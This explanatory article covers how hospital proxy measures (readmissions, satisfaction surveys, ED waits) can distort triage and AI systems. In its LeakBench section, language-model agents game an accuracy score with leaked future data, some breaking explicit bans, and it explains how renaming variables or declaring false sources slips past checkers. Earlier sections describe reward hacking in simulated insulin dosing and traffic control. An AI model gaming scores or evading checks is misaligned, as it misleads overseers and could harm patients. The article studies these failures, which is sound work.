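# Proxy metrics in clinical AI: how readmission rates, satisfaction scores and efficiency targets can distort patient triage

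## Hospital performance measures, patient triage and the AI systems that connect them

Hospital performance measures are numbers that insurers, regulators and managers use to judge how well a hospital cares for its patients. Common ones are the share of patients readmitted within 30 days of discharge, patients' ratings of their stay, and emergency department waiting times. Most are proxy measures, which hospitals record because the outcome that matters, usually the patient's health some months later, is hard to measure. A proxy can improve while patients' health stays the same or gets worse. Improving a measure without improving health is called gaming, whether or not anyone intends it.

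AI systems now influence many of the decisions that affect hospital performance measures. Some influence triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where they should receive it. Others draft the records that hospitals later use to compute their scores. Most of the measures below come from the United States. They are defined by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public insurance for people over 65, which also ties money to them.

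### One patient, from arrival to survey

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman on Medicare arrives at the emergency department at 2 p.m., short of breath. She has heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. A nurse gives her an urgency level. A level too low for her condition is called under-triage, and a level too high is called over-triage. Her record now includes that level and her arrival time, which is the starting point for every waiting-time measure.

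Hospitals currently report two such measures to CMS: the median time that patients sent home spend in the emergency department, and the share of patients who leave before anyone sees them. CMS's *Upcoming Emergency Care Access and Timeliness (ECAT) eCQM* announces a replacement, voluntary from January 2027 and mandatory a year later. Under the definition in CMS's *Emergency Care Access & Timeliness (HOQR)*, a visit counts against the hospital if the patient waits more than an hour for a treatment room, leaves without an evaluation, waits in the department for more than four hours after the decision to admit ("boarding"), or spends more than eight hours there in total.

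Suppose the woman gets a room at 2:50, the doctor decides at 6 to admit her, and a bed upstairs opens at 11. She has boarded for five hours and spent nine in the department. The visit fails two criteria but counts only once.

The nine-hour visit fails if the doctor admits her, but the same visit can pass if the doctor keeps her under observation, which is hospital care that Medicare bills as outpatient care. CMS leaves observation patients out of the boarding and eight-hour criteria because existing electronic records do not clearly separate observation in the emergency department from observation on a ward. Medicare's guide for patients, *Inpatient or outpatient hospital status affects your costs*, describes admission as generally appropriate when the doctor expects the patient to need hospital care across two or more midnights. Without a doctor's order to admit, she remains an outpatient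 even if she sleeps in an ordinary ward bed.

Suppose the doctor does admit her, and she goes home on the fourth day. Her stay is then an index stay, the one from which any readmission is counted. Heart failure is one of six conditions and procedures in CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (HRRP), which counts unplanned admissions within 30 days of discharge, whatever the reason and whichever hospital admits the patient. If she breaks a hip 20 days after discharge and a hospital across town admits her, that counts as a readmission for the first hospital. An observation stay is not an admission, so it can neither start the 30-day period nor count as a readmission.

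A nurse, or increasingly an automated system, may phone a patient in the first week after discharge to ask about her weight, breathing and tablets. No federal measure described here scores the call itself. The hospital can log whether the call reached her and how much staff time it took, and hopes to see the benefit in its readmission rate.

The last number comes from HCAHPS, the standard US survey of patients' experience of a hospital stay, which goes to a random sample of adults between two days and six weeks after discharge. According to CMS's *The HCAHPS Survey* (2024), only people who spent at least one night as an inpatient and left alive are eligible, and the sample omits anyone discharged to a nursing home or hospice. Our patient qualifies because she was an inpatient and went home, but she would not have qualified if she had spent the same nights under observation. The status order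 that a doctor signs on the first evening therefore affects how she counts in the emergency department's score, the readmission rate and the survey, before anyone knows how her treatment will turn out.

### Who uses the three families of measure

Readmission rates matter mostly to Medicare and, through Medicare, to hospital finance departments. CMS compares each hospital's predicted rate with the rate expected for its patients and cuts payment if the predicted rate is far enough above the expected one. Satisfaction scores also reach patients, because CMS publishes them and turns them into star ratings so that people can compare hospitals. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), the patient survey behind these scores also supplies 25% of the score in a second payment programme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing. The published scores lag behind current care. The refresh that CMS (2026)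 announced in November 2026 includes patients discharged as far back as January 2025. A hospital that installs a new system this winter will therefore wait a long time to see its effect in the official ratings, and will probably rely on faster internal surveys in the meantime.

Efficiency measures are more varied. Hospitals report some to CMS, such as the emergency department times, but keep many internal, such as minutes a doctor spends on notes, patients per shift and hours to discharge. Managers use these to plan staffing and decide which software to pay for. Efficiency measures also change sooner than the other two types after a new tool is introduced, so they carry a good deal of weight in purchasing.

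None of the three records whether the woman can climb her stairs in the spring.

### The kinds of AI involved

Risk scores are the oldest and most common of these AI systems. A model takes in diagnoses, laboratory results and past visits, and returns a probability, such as the chance that a patient will deteriorate on the ward or return to the hospital within 30 days. Developers train the model on past records to predict a recorded outcome, called the label.

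Triage decision support applies similar methods when patients arrive. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage. Across four studies of adults in emergency departments, models that predicted critical illness or deterioration reached a pooled AUC of 0.874. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above one who did not; guessing gives 0.5. The models ranked patients well in tests, but Ashour and El-Banna state explicitly that this does not establish better outcomes for patients. For remote triage, where a clinician assesses patients by phone or video, they found operational evidence, with reported cuts of 15% to 40% in time to assessment and of 2 to 8 percentage points in the share of patients leaving unseen. Patients' health may well have improved too, but these proxy measures cannot establish that.

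Language-model assistants answer patients' messages, summarise records and draft discharge instructions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals, in which 31.5% already had generative AI built into their electronic records and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Other tools, called "ambient scribes", listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals using records software from Epic, a leading vendor, had adopted one, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic's customers made up 42.4% of the hospitals in that study, so Epic hospitals with ambient scribes were roughly a quarter of all hospitals in the study. Hospitals also draw diagnoses from these notes, and the diagnoses are used to correct for how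 ill a hospital's patients were.

Developers can train several of these products with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more of it. A bed-management program could in principle learn this way, with shorter stays as the reward. A more common but less visible case in hospitals is the AI assistant built on a language model. Developers routinely tune these models by reinforcement learning on human ratings of their answers, so the assistant a hospital buys has usually been shaped by a reward that someone else chose.

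### Three routes to distortion

A flawed measure can enter a system like this in three places, and it helps to keep them apart because the remedies differ.

A hospital performance measure can serve as an AI model's training label or reward. If a model learns from records in which "readmitted" means "came back as an inpatient", a heart failure patient who returned gasping and spent two nights under observation is recorded as a success. The model will tend to underestimate the risk to similar patients. Models that predict admission have a related weakness. Ashour and El-Banna found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.93 for models of admission and disposition (where the patient goes next), but a high AUC here means that the predictions closely match staff's past decisions. If staff sent some group of patients home too soon, a model with a high AUC may repeat that mistake.

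A hospital may instead use the measure to choose which model or alarm threshold to keep, even if the model was trained on a sound outcome. Scenario modelling in the same review projects that AI-assisted triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed illnesses. Each false alarm occupies a room and a clinician, which lengthens the waits the hospital must report, whereas missed critical illnesses don't appear in waiting-time measures. A manager who compares two thresholds by their effect on waiting times will therefore lean towards the one that misses more patients, without changing the model or intending harm.

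Efficiency measures can also distort which AI tools hospitals buy. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) reports results from tools in live use: a 27% cut in time spent on notes per appointment at Intermountain Health, and a nurse at Mercy who said she saved about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift. The Intermountain figure covers only clinicians who used the tool in ten or more encounters, who may be the ones it suited, and on the same page the association promotes a webinar with the vendor. The savings could still be real and welcome, but they don't measure the accuracy of the notes. A hospital that renews contracts based only on staff time saved will keep a fast tool over a slower one that writes more accurate notes.

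Finally, the measure can be a target for the staff who use the AI system's output. Staff on a ward with a readmission target can use an accurate readmission score to book a patient an early clinic visit. They can also use it to flag her so that, if she comes back, the emergency department keeps her under observation instead of admitting her. Both uses lower the readmission rate, and the score is equally accurate in both.

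A measure can distort triage without the software learning the distortion, unless the measure is the label or reward. An auditor who inspects only the model will therefore miss a badly chosen threshold or a ward working to the wrong target. These routes can also combine. If staff move returning patients into observation and the hospital then retrains its model on the new records, the staff's habit becomes part of the label.

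### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The underlying principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a reformulation by Keith Hoskin that Marilyn Strathern popularised.

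The slogan combines several failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together. The three routes describe where a measure begins to influence a system, and the variants describe how the measure then stops tracking the goal.

In the **regressional** variant, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for lucky noise. For survey scores, let *r* be the share of the variation that reflects real differences between hospitals. If scores and noise are both normally distributed, a hospital that scores *d* points above average is expected to be only *r* × *d* points better than average. CMS aims for a reliability of at least 0.8 on most of its survey measures and asks for 300 completed surveys a year to reach it. Taking reliability as *r*, a ten-point lead then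 reflects an expected real difference of about eight points. On a ward with a few dozen surveys, *r* might be 0.5, and the expected difference would be five points. If a hospital pilots a bedside chatbot on twenty wards and copies the settings of the top-scoring one, it has chosen those settings partly because of luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, since one can discount high scores as above, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate but doesn't remove the noise from the selection.

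In the **extremal** variant of Goodhart's law, the link between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Among hospitals with middling readmission rates, a lower rate may well go with better discharge planning. But when the rate is already very low, the remaining readmissions are mostly patients who need a bed, as people with advanced heart failure periodically do, and a hospital can reduce the rate further only by keeping them out. Data from the ordinary range give little warning of this, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one.

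In a **causal** failure, the measure and the goal move together, but acting on the measure does not move the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as a non-causal relationship between the two. For example, a short wait for a treatment room tends to go with prompt treatment because a well-staffed department manages both. If a hospital partitions a corridor into private bays, patients reach a "room" sooner and the one-hour clock stops, but the doctor comes no earlier. The same problem can occur in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training on that reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

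**Adversarial** cases arise when someone else, with their own goals, responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the regulator creates the conflict by paying for the number. They call these cobra effects, after the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them. *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (Nautilus, 2018), an opinion piece, asserts that hospitals put off readmissions until day 31 and that British emergency departments redefined what counted as waiting. It illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it happens. Software could in principle respond to a measure in the same way. According to the 2022 paper on reward models, the models studied were too weak for adversarial strategies, but later ones might not be. Today's models are far more capable.

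Pressure on a proxy does not always cause harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi show mathematically that it can keep improving the goal even as the correlation between the two disappears, or it can drive the goal to its minimum. The result depends on how the proxy's error is distributed, particularly how often it is very large, and on how that error is related to the goal.

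## How optimising an imperfect score can harm the outcome it stands for

Whether pressure on a proxy measure helps or harms patients depends largely on what the system under pressure can do to change it. Reinforcement learning researchers study this with two scores. The true objective is what the designer or the hospital wants, such as patients being alive and well some months after discharge. The proxy is the score the system works to raise. Both can score a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as when a discharged patient comes back breathless. A gap between the two scores matters little as long as they rank policies in the same order. The harm starts when a change of policy improves the proxy but worsens the true objective.

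### Three discharge policies

A hypothetical hospital discharges 1,000 patients and can run its service in three ways. Under policy A, its current practice, 200 patients are readmitted and 50 die. Policy B adds better follow-up after discharge, which reduces readmissions to 180 and deaths to 46. Under policy C, the emergency department sends home many of the patients who come back, so readmissions fall to 150, but deaths rise to 58. For simplicity, the true objective here is fewer deaths, although a real one would also cover how well the survivors live.

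A manager or program that minimises readmissions picks C, the policy with the most deaths, and needs no information about deaths to do so.

An obvious repair is to add a penalty for each death. Let *w* be the number of readmissions that one death counts for, so that a policy's score is readmissions + *w* × deaths, and lower is better. B then beats C when

180 + 46*w* < 150 + 58*w*,

which simplifies to 12*w* > 30, or *w* > 2.5.

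| Policy | Readmissions | Deaths | Score at *w* = 2 | Score at *w* = 5 | Score at *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current practice | 200 | 50 | 300 | 450 | 700 |
| B: better follow-up | 180 | 46 | 272 | 410 | 640 |
| C: returning patients sent home | 150 | 58 | 266 | 440 | 730 |

A penalty for deaths can be large enough to give the best policy the best score but too small to prevent a harmful change. Hardly anyone would count a death as less than 2.5 readmissions, so a weight that makes B win seems easy to justify. At *w* = 5, B does win, but C still scores better than A, even though eight more patients die under C. If the hospital can't afford the follow-up staff that B needs, or a learning system hasn't yet tried B, moving from A to C would still improve the penalised score. The score ranks all three policies in the same order as deaths do only when *w* is above 6.25.

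### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They use "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. To make this precise they compare pairs of policies. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

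J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable over a set of policies if no switch from one policy in the set to another raises one reward while lowering the other.

In the hypothetical hospital, fewer readmissions and fewer deaths are a hackable pair because switching from A to C reduces readmissions but increases deaths. If C is not an option, the pair is unhackable because B is better than A on both measures. The readmission rate can therefore be a safe target for a discharge team that can only book clinic visits, but an unsafe one for a team that also decides whom the emergency department admits.

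Skalse and colleagues illustrate how much a proxy can safely leave out with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and bedroom, no change of cleaning plan can raise the robot's reward while lowering the total value to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot will choose to clean the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth more to the owner. In this example, an omission is harmless only if everything left out is worth no more in total than any single thing left in. A readmission rate falls far short of that condition because it leaves out death, pain and disability.

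A stricter general result holds when policies may include chance, such as sending home 3% of returning patients at random. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they order all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies of equal value lie on flat surfaces. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs do exist, as with A and B.

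This makes almost every hospital measure hackable, which limits the definition's practical use. A measure counts as hackable if a harmful step exists, whether or not any real system would take it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are conservative, and suggest that later work ask when a hackable proxy is safe enough under limited optimisation.

### Why a good correlation in past data can fail

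In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking in a way that is closer to how people choose measures. Someone sees that a number has risen and fallen with the outcome in a running service, and adopts that number as the measure. The base policy is the behaviour that produced the past data. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. If policy A is the base, policy C is reward hacking because it results in 58 deaths against A's 50, and policy B is not.

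The correlation can be real under one policy and fail under another. Under policy A, the emergency doctors admit nearly everyone who returns seriously ill, so a readmission in the hospital's records usually marks a patient who got worse, and a patient without one has usually stayed well. The records contain very few patients who came back seriously ill and were sent home the same evening, so those patients barely affect *r*. Policy C makes them common, and their lack of a readmission doesn't indicate good health. A system that searches for low readmission numbers will tend to find policies like C, because refusing a bed lowers the number faster than helping someone recover. The search itself therefore brings about the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

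Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, spell out the worst case: where the base policy never goes, a correlation puts no limit at all on how bad the true reward can be. Nearer to past practice there is a limit, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove what it is:

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)].

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. *D* is the chi-squared divergence, which is zero when the new policy produces the same mix of situations and actions as the base policy and grows quickly as the mix changes.

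If *r* = 0.8, a cautious change with *D* = 0.25 that improves the proxy by 0.4 must improve the true objective by at least 0.125. A bolder change with *D* = 4 might improve the proxy by 1.0, more than twice as much, but the formula's lower bound is then −0.25, so patients could end up worse off. The formula doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the old one never did.

The result suggests rewarding the system for its proxy score and penalising it for moving away from past practice. This requires an estimate of *D*, which Laidlaw and colleagues get from a second neural network that learns to tell which policy a situation came from. Liu and colleagues found that this network had too little training in the original method, so the resulting policies still reached situations that the base policy rarely or never met. A hospital would also need some measurement of the true outcome to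 know *r*.

### Insulin dosing with cost as the reward

The clearest medical demonstration is a task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), built around a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Every five minutes, the learning system receives the simulated patient's glucose readings and insulin doses from the last four hours and chooses how much insulin to give. In the version that later researchers use, the true objective is a standard measure of health risk from abnormal glucose levels, and the proxy is the expected cost of treatment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes this cost as covering insulin and hospital visits. Each run lasts 5,760 decisions, or 20 simulated days.

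In results from Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy trained on cost lowered costs but steeply raised health risk, even though those costs included hospital visits. They report the true reward in thousands, as the median of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better. The base policy scored −72.6, while the policy trained on cost scored −599.0, about eight times as bad. Training directly on health risk gave −43.4, so the simulator did leave room for improvement.

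A reviewer who compared single doses from the cost-trained policy and the base policy would see little to object to. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the cost-trained policy as one that tends to give slightly less insulin. Over many doses the shortfall adds up, and the patient's typical glucose level ends far outside the healthy range. The same problem defeats a common technical safeguard, which is to penalise the system for choosing different doses from the base policy. This left the true reward at about −73 or −75, no real improvement on the base policy. Penalising the system for bringing the patient into unusual states gave −47.6, but only at the best penalty strength. Liu and colleagues object that finding that strength required knowledge of the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have in practice.

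Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried repairing the reward instead. Their method compares runs of the trained policy with those of a reference policy and learns a correction from judgements about which run is better. It beat every alternative they tested on the insulin task. But when they trained on the repaired reward for longer than the repair process had, performance on this task eventually got worse again. The judgements were also simulated from the true health measure, which favours the method more than judgements from a panel of busy clinicians could.

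In the original experiment, Pan and colleagues treated health risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective, as it might be for a patient who struggles to pay for insulin. Larger neural networks lowered the risk of dangerously low glucose but gave more insulin, and the total cost of treatment rose, based on $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. Whether a number is a proxy depends on whose objective one has in mind, and a hospital's finance department and its patients may well have different objectives.

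These are tests of models on a simulated patient. Pan and colleagues deliberately constructed flawed rewards, so the results don't show how often the rewards in real medical software are flawed. Of their nine flawed rewards, across insulin dosing, traffic control, pandemic policy and an Atari game, five led to a drop in the true reward and four did not. Most of the proxies were still positively correlated with the true reward after training, including some whose optimisation had lowered it.

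The traffic task most resembles policy C. The reward was the average speed of all cars near a motorway junction, used as a proxy for short journeys. Small networks learned to merge their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Average speed rose because the main road flowed freely, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew, and there was no sign of the change in the smaller networks' results. For a hospital, good results from an earlier, weaker version of a system would therefore be limited evidence about a stronger version trained on the same reward.

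### Paying for stability in intensive care

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, tested several rewards, including survival itself. They trained treatment policies on past intensive-care records for three tasks: fluids and blood-pressure drugs for 7,501 patients with sepsis, ventilator settings for 2,168 patients, and the intensity of continuous dialysis for 857. The survival reward was +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if the patient died there. Of the trained policies, those using this reward scored lowest for sepsis and ventilation. Xu and colleagues explain that a single signal at the end of a stay gives little information about which of many hourly decisions mattered, since a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. Counting deaths worked for comparing totals for three whole policies, but it is much harder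 to use for teaching a system what to do each hour.

Designers therefore add smaller rewards during treatment for good vital signs or organ function. Xu and colleagues call the simple version "naive shaping" and report that it teaches a policy to keep patients safe but not improving, because each stable hour adds to the reward. For illustration, suppose a policy receives a stability score between 0 and 1 for each hour of care. It would get 14 points for keeping a patient at 0.7 for 20 hours, but fewer than 4 for a patient who improves from 0.7 to 0.9 in four hours and leaves intensive care.

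The paper's own system, medR, uses a language model to write a reward function based on changes in the patient's condition. Ignoring some discounting, the reward is now 0 for the patient who stays at 0.7 and 0.2 for the one who recovers. The reward also shrinks as the stay goes on, gives less weight to older measurements, and includes a penalty for more intensive treatment.

The arithmetic of naive shaping creates an incentive to hold patients steady, but whether a policy in use would act on it remains unknown. The evidence is indirect, because none of the policies treated anyone. Xu and colleagues infer the pattern mainly from how candidate reward functions behave on past records, where the naive ones tracked survival and organ function well but poorly tracked gains in stability relative to the dose of treatment. They then estimated how well each trained policy would have done by reweighting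 the recorded cases, using a reward written by another language model. Higher scores are better, and medR's best version scored −12.37 for sepsis and −18.42 for ventilation, against −17.73 and −24.30 for the naive combination. For dialysis the scores were −34.73 and −35.57, but both had uncertainty ranges of more than 30 points, so that comparison is inconclusive. A different scoring reward might also have changed the order, including the poor result for rewarding survival alone.

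### AI agents that build mortality models

In the insulin and intensive-care experiments, the learning system chose treatments. AI agents now also build the prediction models that hospitals use, and the score they try to raise is the model's accuracy in testing. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what such agents do to get a high score.

Every LeakBench task is to build a model that predicts whether a patient will die during the current hospital stay. Bao and colleagues used three sets of records. The first consists of computer-generated admissions to several hospitals, with about 8% mortality. The second is MIMIC-IV, a public research database, with 430,731 real adult admissions and 2.0% mortality. The third has 1.79 million real admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, with 0.52% mortality. The model must predict at admission, or 24 hours later for MIMIC-IV.

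The records also contain information from later in the stay, such as length of stay, procedures, complications that developed in hospital and late laboratory results. These all help to "predict" death in a finished record, but none of them exists when the patient arrives. A model that uses them tests well on old records but cannot perform as well on a new patient, a problem known as leakage.

In MIMIC-IV, leakage raised the usual score, the AUC, by only 0.07, which could pass for an ordinary improvement, but it raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by 0.38. The AUPRC depends heavily on how many of the patients flagged as high-risk die, so it is more revealing when deaths are rare. In the Chinese records, one language-model agent produced a model with an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without the leaking information. But a simple program that adds whichever variable improves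 the score most chose every leaking variable in all ten runs, whether it was maximising the AUC or the AUPRC. The program contains no language model, so the tendency to choose leaking variables comes from maximising the score.

Bao and colleagues then gave language-model agents the generated records, a Python environment and one of several instructions, with ten runs for each. The unconstrained instruction was to maximise the AUC and did not state the time of prediction. The constrained instruction added that the model must predict at admission and use no later information. Two further conditions, run only in August 2026, added a warning about an audit and then feedback from an automatic checker. The table shows in how many runs the agent used leaking information.

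| Instruction | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6-astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the AUC | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Also predict at admission | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Also warned of an audit | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| Checker's feedback | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |

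Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, used no leaking information with or without the constraint. This was a single blinded run in a chat window, so it shows that a current model can avoid such information unprompted but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. Ten runs is also a small sample, since zero leaks in ten is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 31%.

Bao and colleagues distinguish between the first two rows. An agent told only to maximise the AUC has a badly specified objective. It did what it was told, but the person who wrote the instruction left out something essential. An agent that uses later information after an explicit ban has broken an instruction, which is closer to what researchers call specification gaming. All the leakage from the two September models came from badly specified objectives, and adding one sentence to the instruction removed it. Agents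 broke instructions only in the August runs with older models, for which Bao and colleagues no longer have the full logs, and they decline to infer intent in either case. A hospital can fix the first problem with clearer task descriptions, but the second calls for checks that don't rely on the agent's compliance.

None of this took place in patient care. The comparison in the table used generated patients, and the work on real records used completed hospital stays. The agents submitted models that looked better than they were. Patients would be harmed only if a hospital accepted such a model and acted on its predictions, and LeakBench does not test the reviews that might prevent this. A triage model that needs the patient's length of stay would probably fail visibly on its first day of use. But a diagnosis that coders add after discharge is easier to miss, because it appears in the record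 alongside those made on arrival. Bao and colleagues also note that independent clinicians have not yet confirmed the team's rulings on which information counts as too late.

Catching the leaks did not require advanced AI. A list of forbidden variable names worked until the researchers renamed "length of stay" to something like "severity index", and then it caught nothing. A fixed program that traced each variable to its source and recording time caught the leak in all ten runs, whatever the variable was called, and could then drop the variable and refit the model. The program rejects any newly constructed variable if the agent doesn't declare its source. But it doesn't check whether the declared source is true, so an agent could still get a leaking variable through by declaring a false source.

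## How a hospital's readmission rate can fall without better health

Medicare's readmissions program, the HRRP, began cutting payments in October 2012, and readmission rates for the conditions it targeted fell in the years around its launch. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall reflects better care. The rest may reflect hospitals treating returning patients without admitting them, as under policy C in the hypothetical hospital. Judging this requires knowing what a hospital gains under the formula from each patient it does not readmit.

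### How Medicare calculates the penalty

The HRRP covers heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip or knee replacement. Only the first unplanned readmission within 30 days after an index stay counts, as Gupta's *Online Appendix* (2020) explains. A patient who comes back on day 5 and again on day 20 counts as one readmission, so the formula gives the hospital no reason to prevent the second.

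CMS then corrects for how ill the patients were. It fits a statistical model in which each patient's chance of readmission depends on age, recorded illnesses and an effect for the hospital. The predicted number of readmissions is the sum of these chances using the hospital's own effect, and the expected number is the sum using an average hospital's effect. The excess readmission ratio is the predicted number divided by the expected number. If a hospital's heart failure patients have a predicted rate of 21.6% and an expected rate of 20%, the ratio is 1.08. Recording more illnesses raises the expected rate, so the ratio also depends on record keeping.

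A ratio above 1 does not automatically cost the hospital money. CMS compares it with the median ratio in a peer group of hospitals that have a similar share of patients on both Medicare and full Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Gupta gives the formula from the program's early years, when the threshold was 1. With the peer median in its place, it becomes:

penalty rate = sum over conditions of [max(0, excess ratio − peer median) × payments for that condition] ÷ payments for all stays.

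The law caps the penalty rate at 3%. CMS applies the rate to Medicare's base payments for all of the hospital's Medicare inpatients, not only those with the six conditions.

Suppose a hospital received $100 million in base payments over the two years that CMS examines. For simplicity, assume it has enough patients in only three of the categories.

| Condition | Payments | Excess ratio | Peer median | Payments for excess readmissions |
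|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | $6 million | 1.08 | 1.00 | $480,000 |
| Pneumonia | $5 million | 1.05 | 1.01 | $200,000 |
| Hip or knee replacement | $4 million | 0.90 | 1.00 | $0 |

The total is $680,000, or 0.68% of $100 million. If the hospital earns $50 million in base payments in the penalty year, it loses $340,000. At the 3% cap it would lose $1.5 million. Its good result for joint replacement earns no credit against the other two. (This is a simplified version of CMS's calculation.)

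Suppose the $6 million paid for 600 heart failure stays at $10,000 each, and CMS expects 120 of them to end in readmission. One fewer readmission would lower the ratio by 1/120 and save the hospital $50,000 (1/120 of $6 million), five times the price of a stay. The saving would come in two instalments because the two-year periods overlap, so each readmission affects two years' penalties. The real saving is smaller because the model pulls each hospital's predicted rate towards the average, and a hospital already below its peer median saves nothing.

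### Fiscal 2027 and the sepsis measure

For fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, CMS is penalising 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, up from 2,304 the year before, as Pifer Parduhn reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (2026). A formula based on a median can penalise four-fifths of hospitals because a hospital needs to exceed the median for only one condition. The penalties also count patients in Medicare Advantage for the first time, and these private plans now cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. The rise of 30 hospitals is therefore weak evidence of whether care got worse, because the two years' penalties are based on different groups of patients.

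Most penalties are small. According to preliminary fiscal 2026 figures in Becker's Hospital Review, 70.1% of hospitals faced a penalty below 1% and 8.1% faced a penalty of 1% or more.

CMS will add sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to its readmission penalties as the seventh condition. The final rule sets the start at fiscal 2030, a year later than CMS had proposed. Hospitals will first get confidential reports in fiscal 2028 and 2029, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance staff, gives the period behind the 2030 penalties as July 2026 to June 2028, so sepsis patients whom hospitals discharge this winter will count despite the delay. CMS estimates that the measure would raise the average penalised hospital's loss by about $63,500 a year.

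### Observation in place of admission

Hospitals can reduce readmissions by keeping patients well, for example by checking their medication before discharge and seeing them soon afterwards. The rate also falls if staff place returning patients under observation instead of admitting them, send them home from the emergency department, delay admission until more than 30 days after discharge, or avoid high-risk patients. It falls too when patients die before they can be readmitted. The studies of these effects describe decisions by hospital staff, and none tested an AI system.

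Suppose that after 1,000 index stays, 200 patients return to a hospital within 30 days. The hospital admits 170, keeps 10 under observation and sends 20 home from the emergency department, so its readmission rate is 17%. The next year the same 200 patients return with the same complaints, but doctors keep 30 of the 170 under observation instead of admitting them. The rate drops to 14%, though 200 patients still came back. Those 30 may even have received the same care, because many observation stays are clinically indistinguishable from short admissions, as Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues note in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (2022).

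Sabbatini and colleagues measured this effect nationally, using 8.9 million hospital stays from a 20% sample of Medicare claims for 2008 to 2015. They compared the three conditions that the HRRP first targeted (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) with conditions it did not target. They calculated the readmission rate in the official way, then again with observation stays counted both as index stays and as readmissions. The table compares the period before the program's announcement with the period after penalties began.

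| | Official definition | Observation stays counted |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted conditions | 22.14% to 20.65% (−1.48 points) | 23.32% to 22.66% (−0.66 points) |
| Other conditions | 18.24% to 17.11% (−1.13 points) | 18.58% to 17.82% (−0.76 points) |
| Extra change in targeted conditions | −0.35 points | +0.10 points, not significant |

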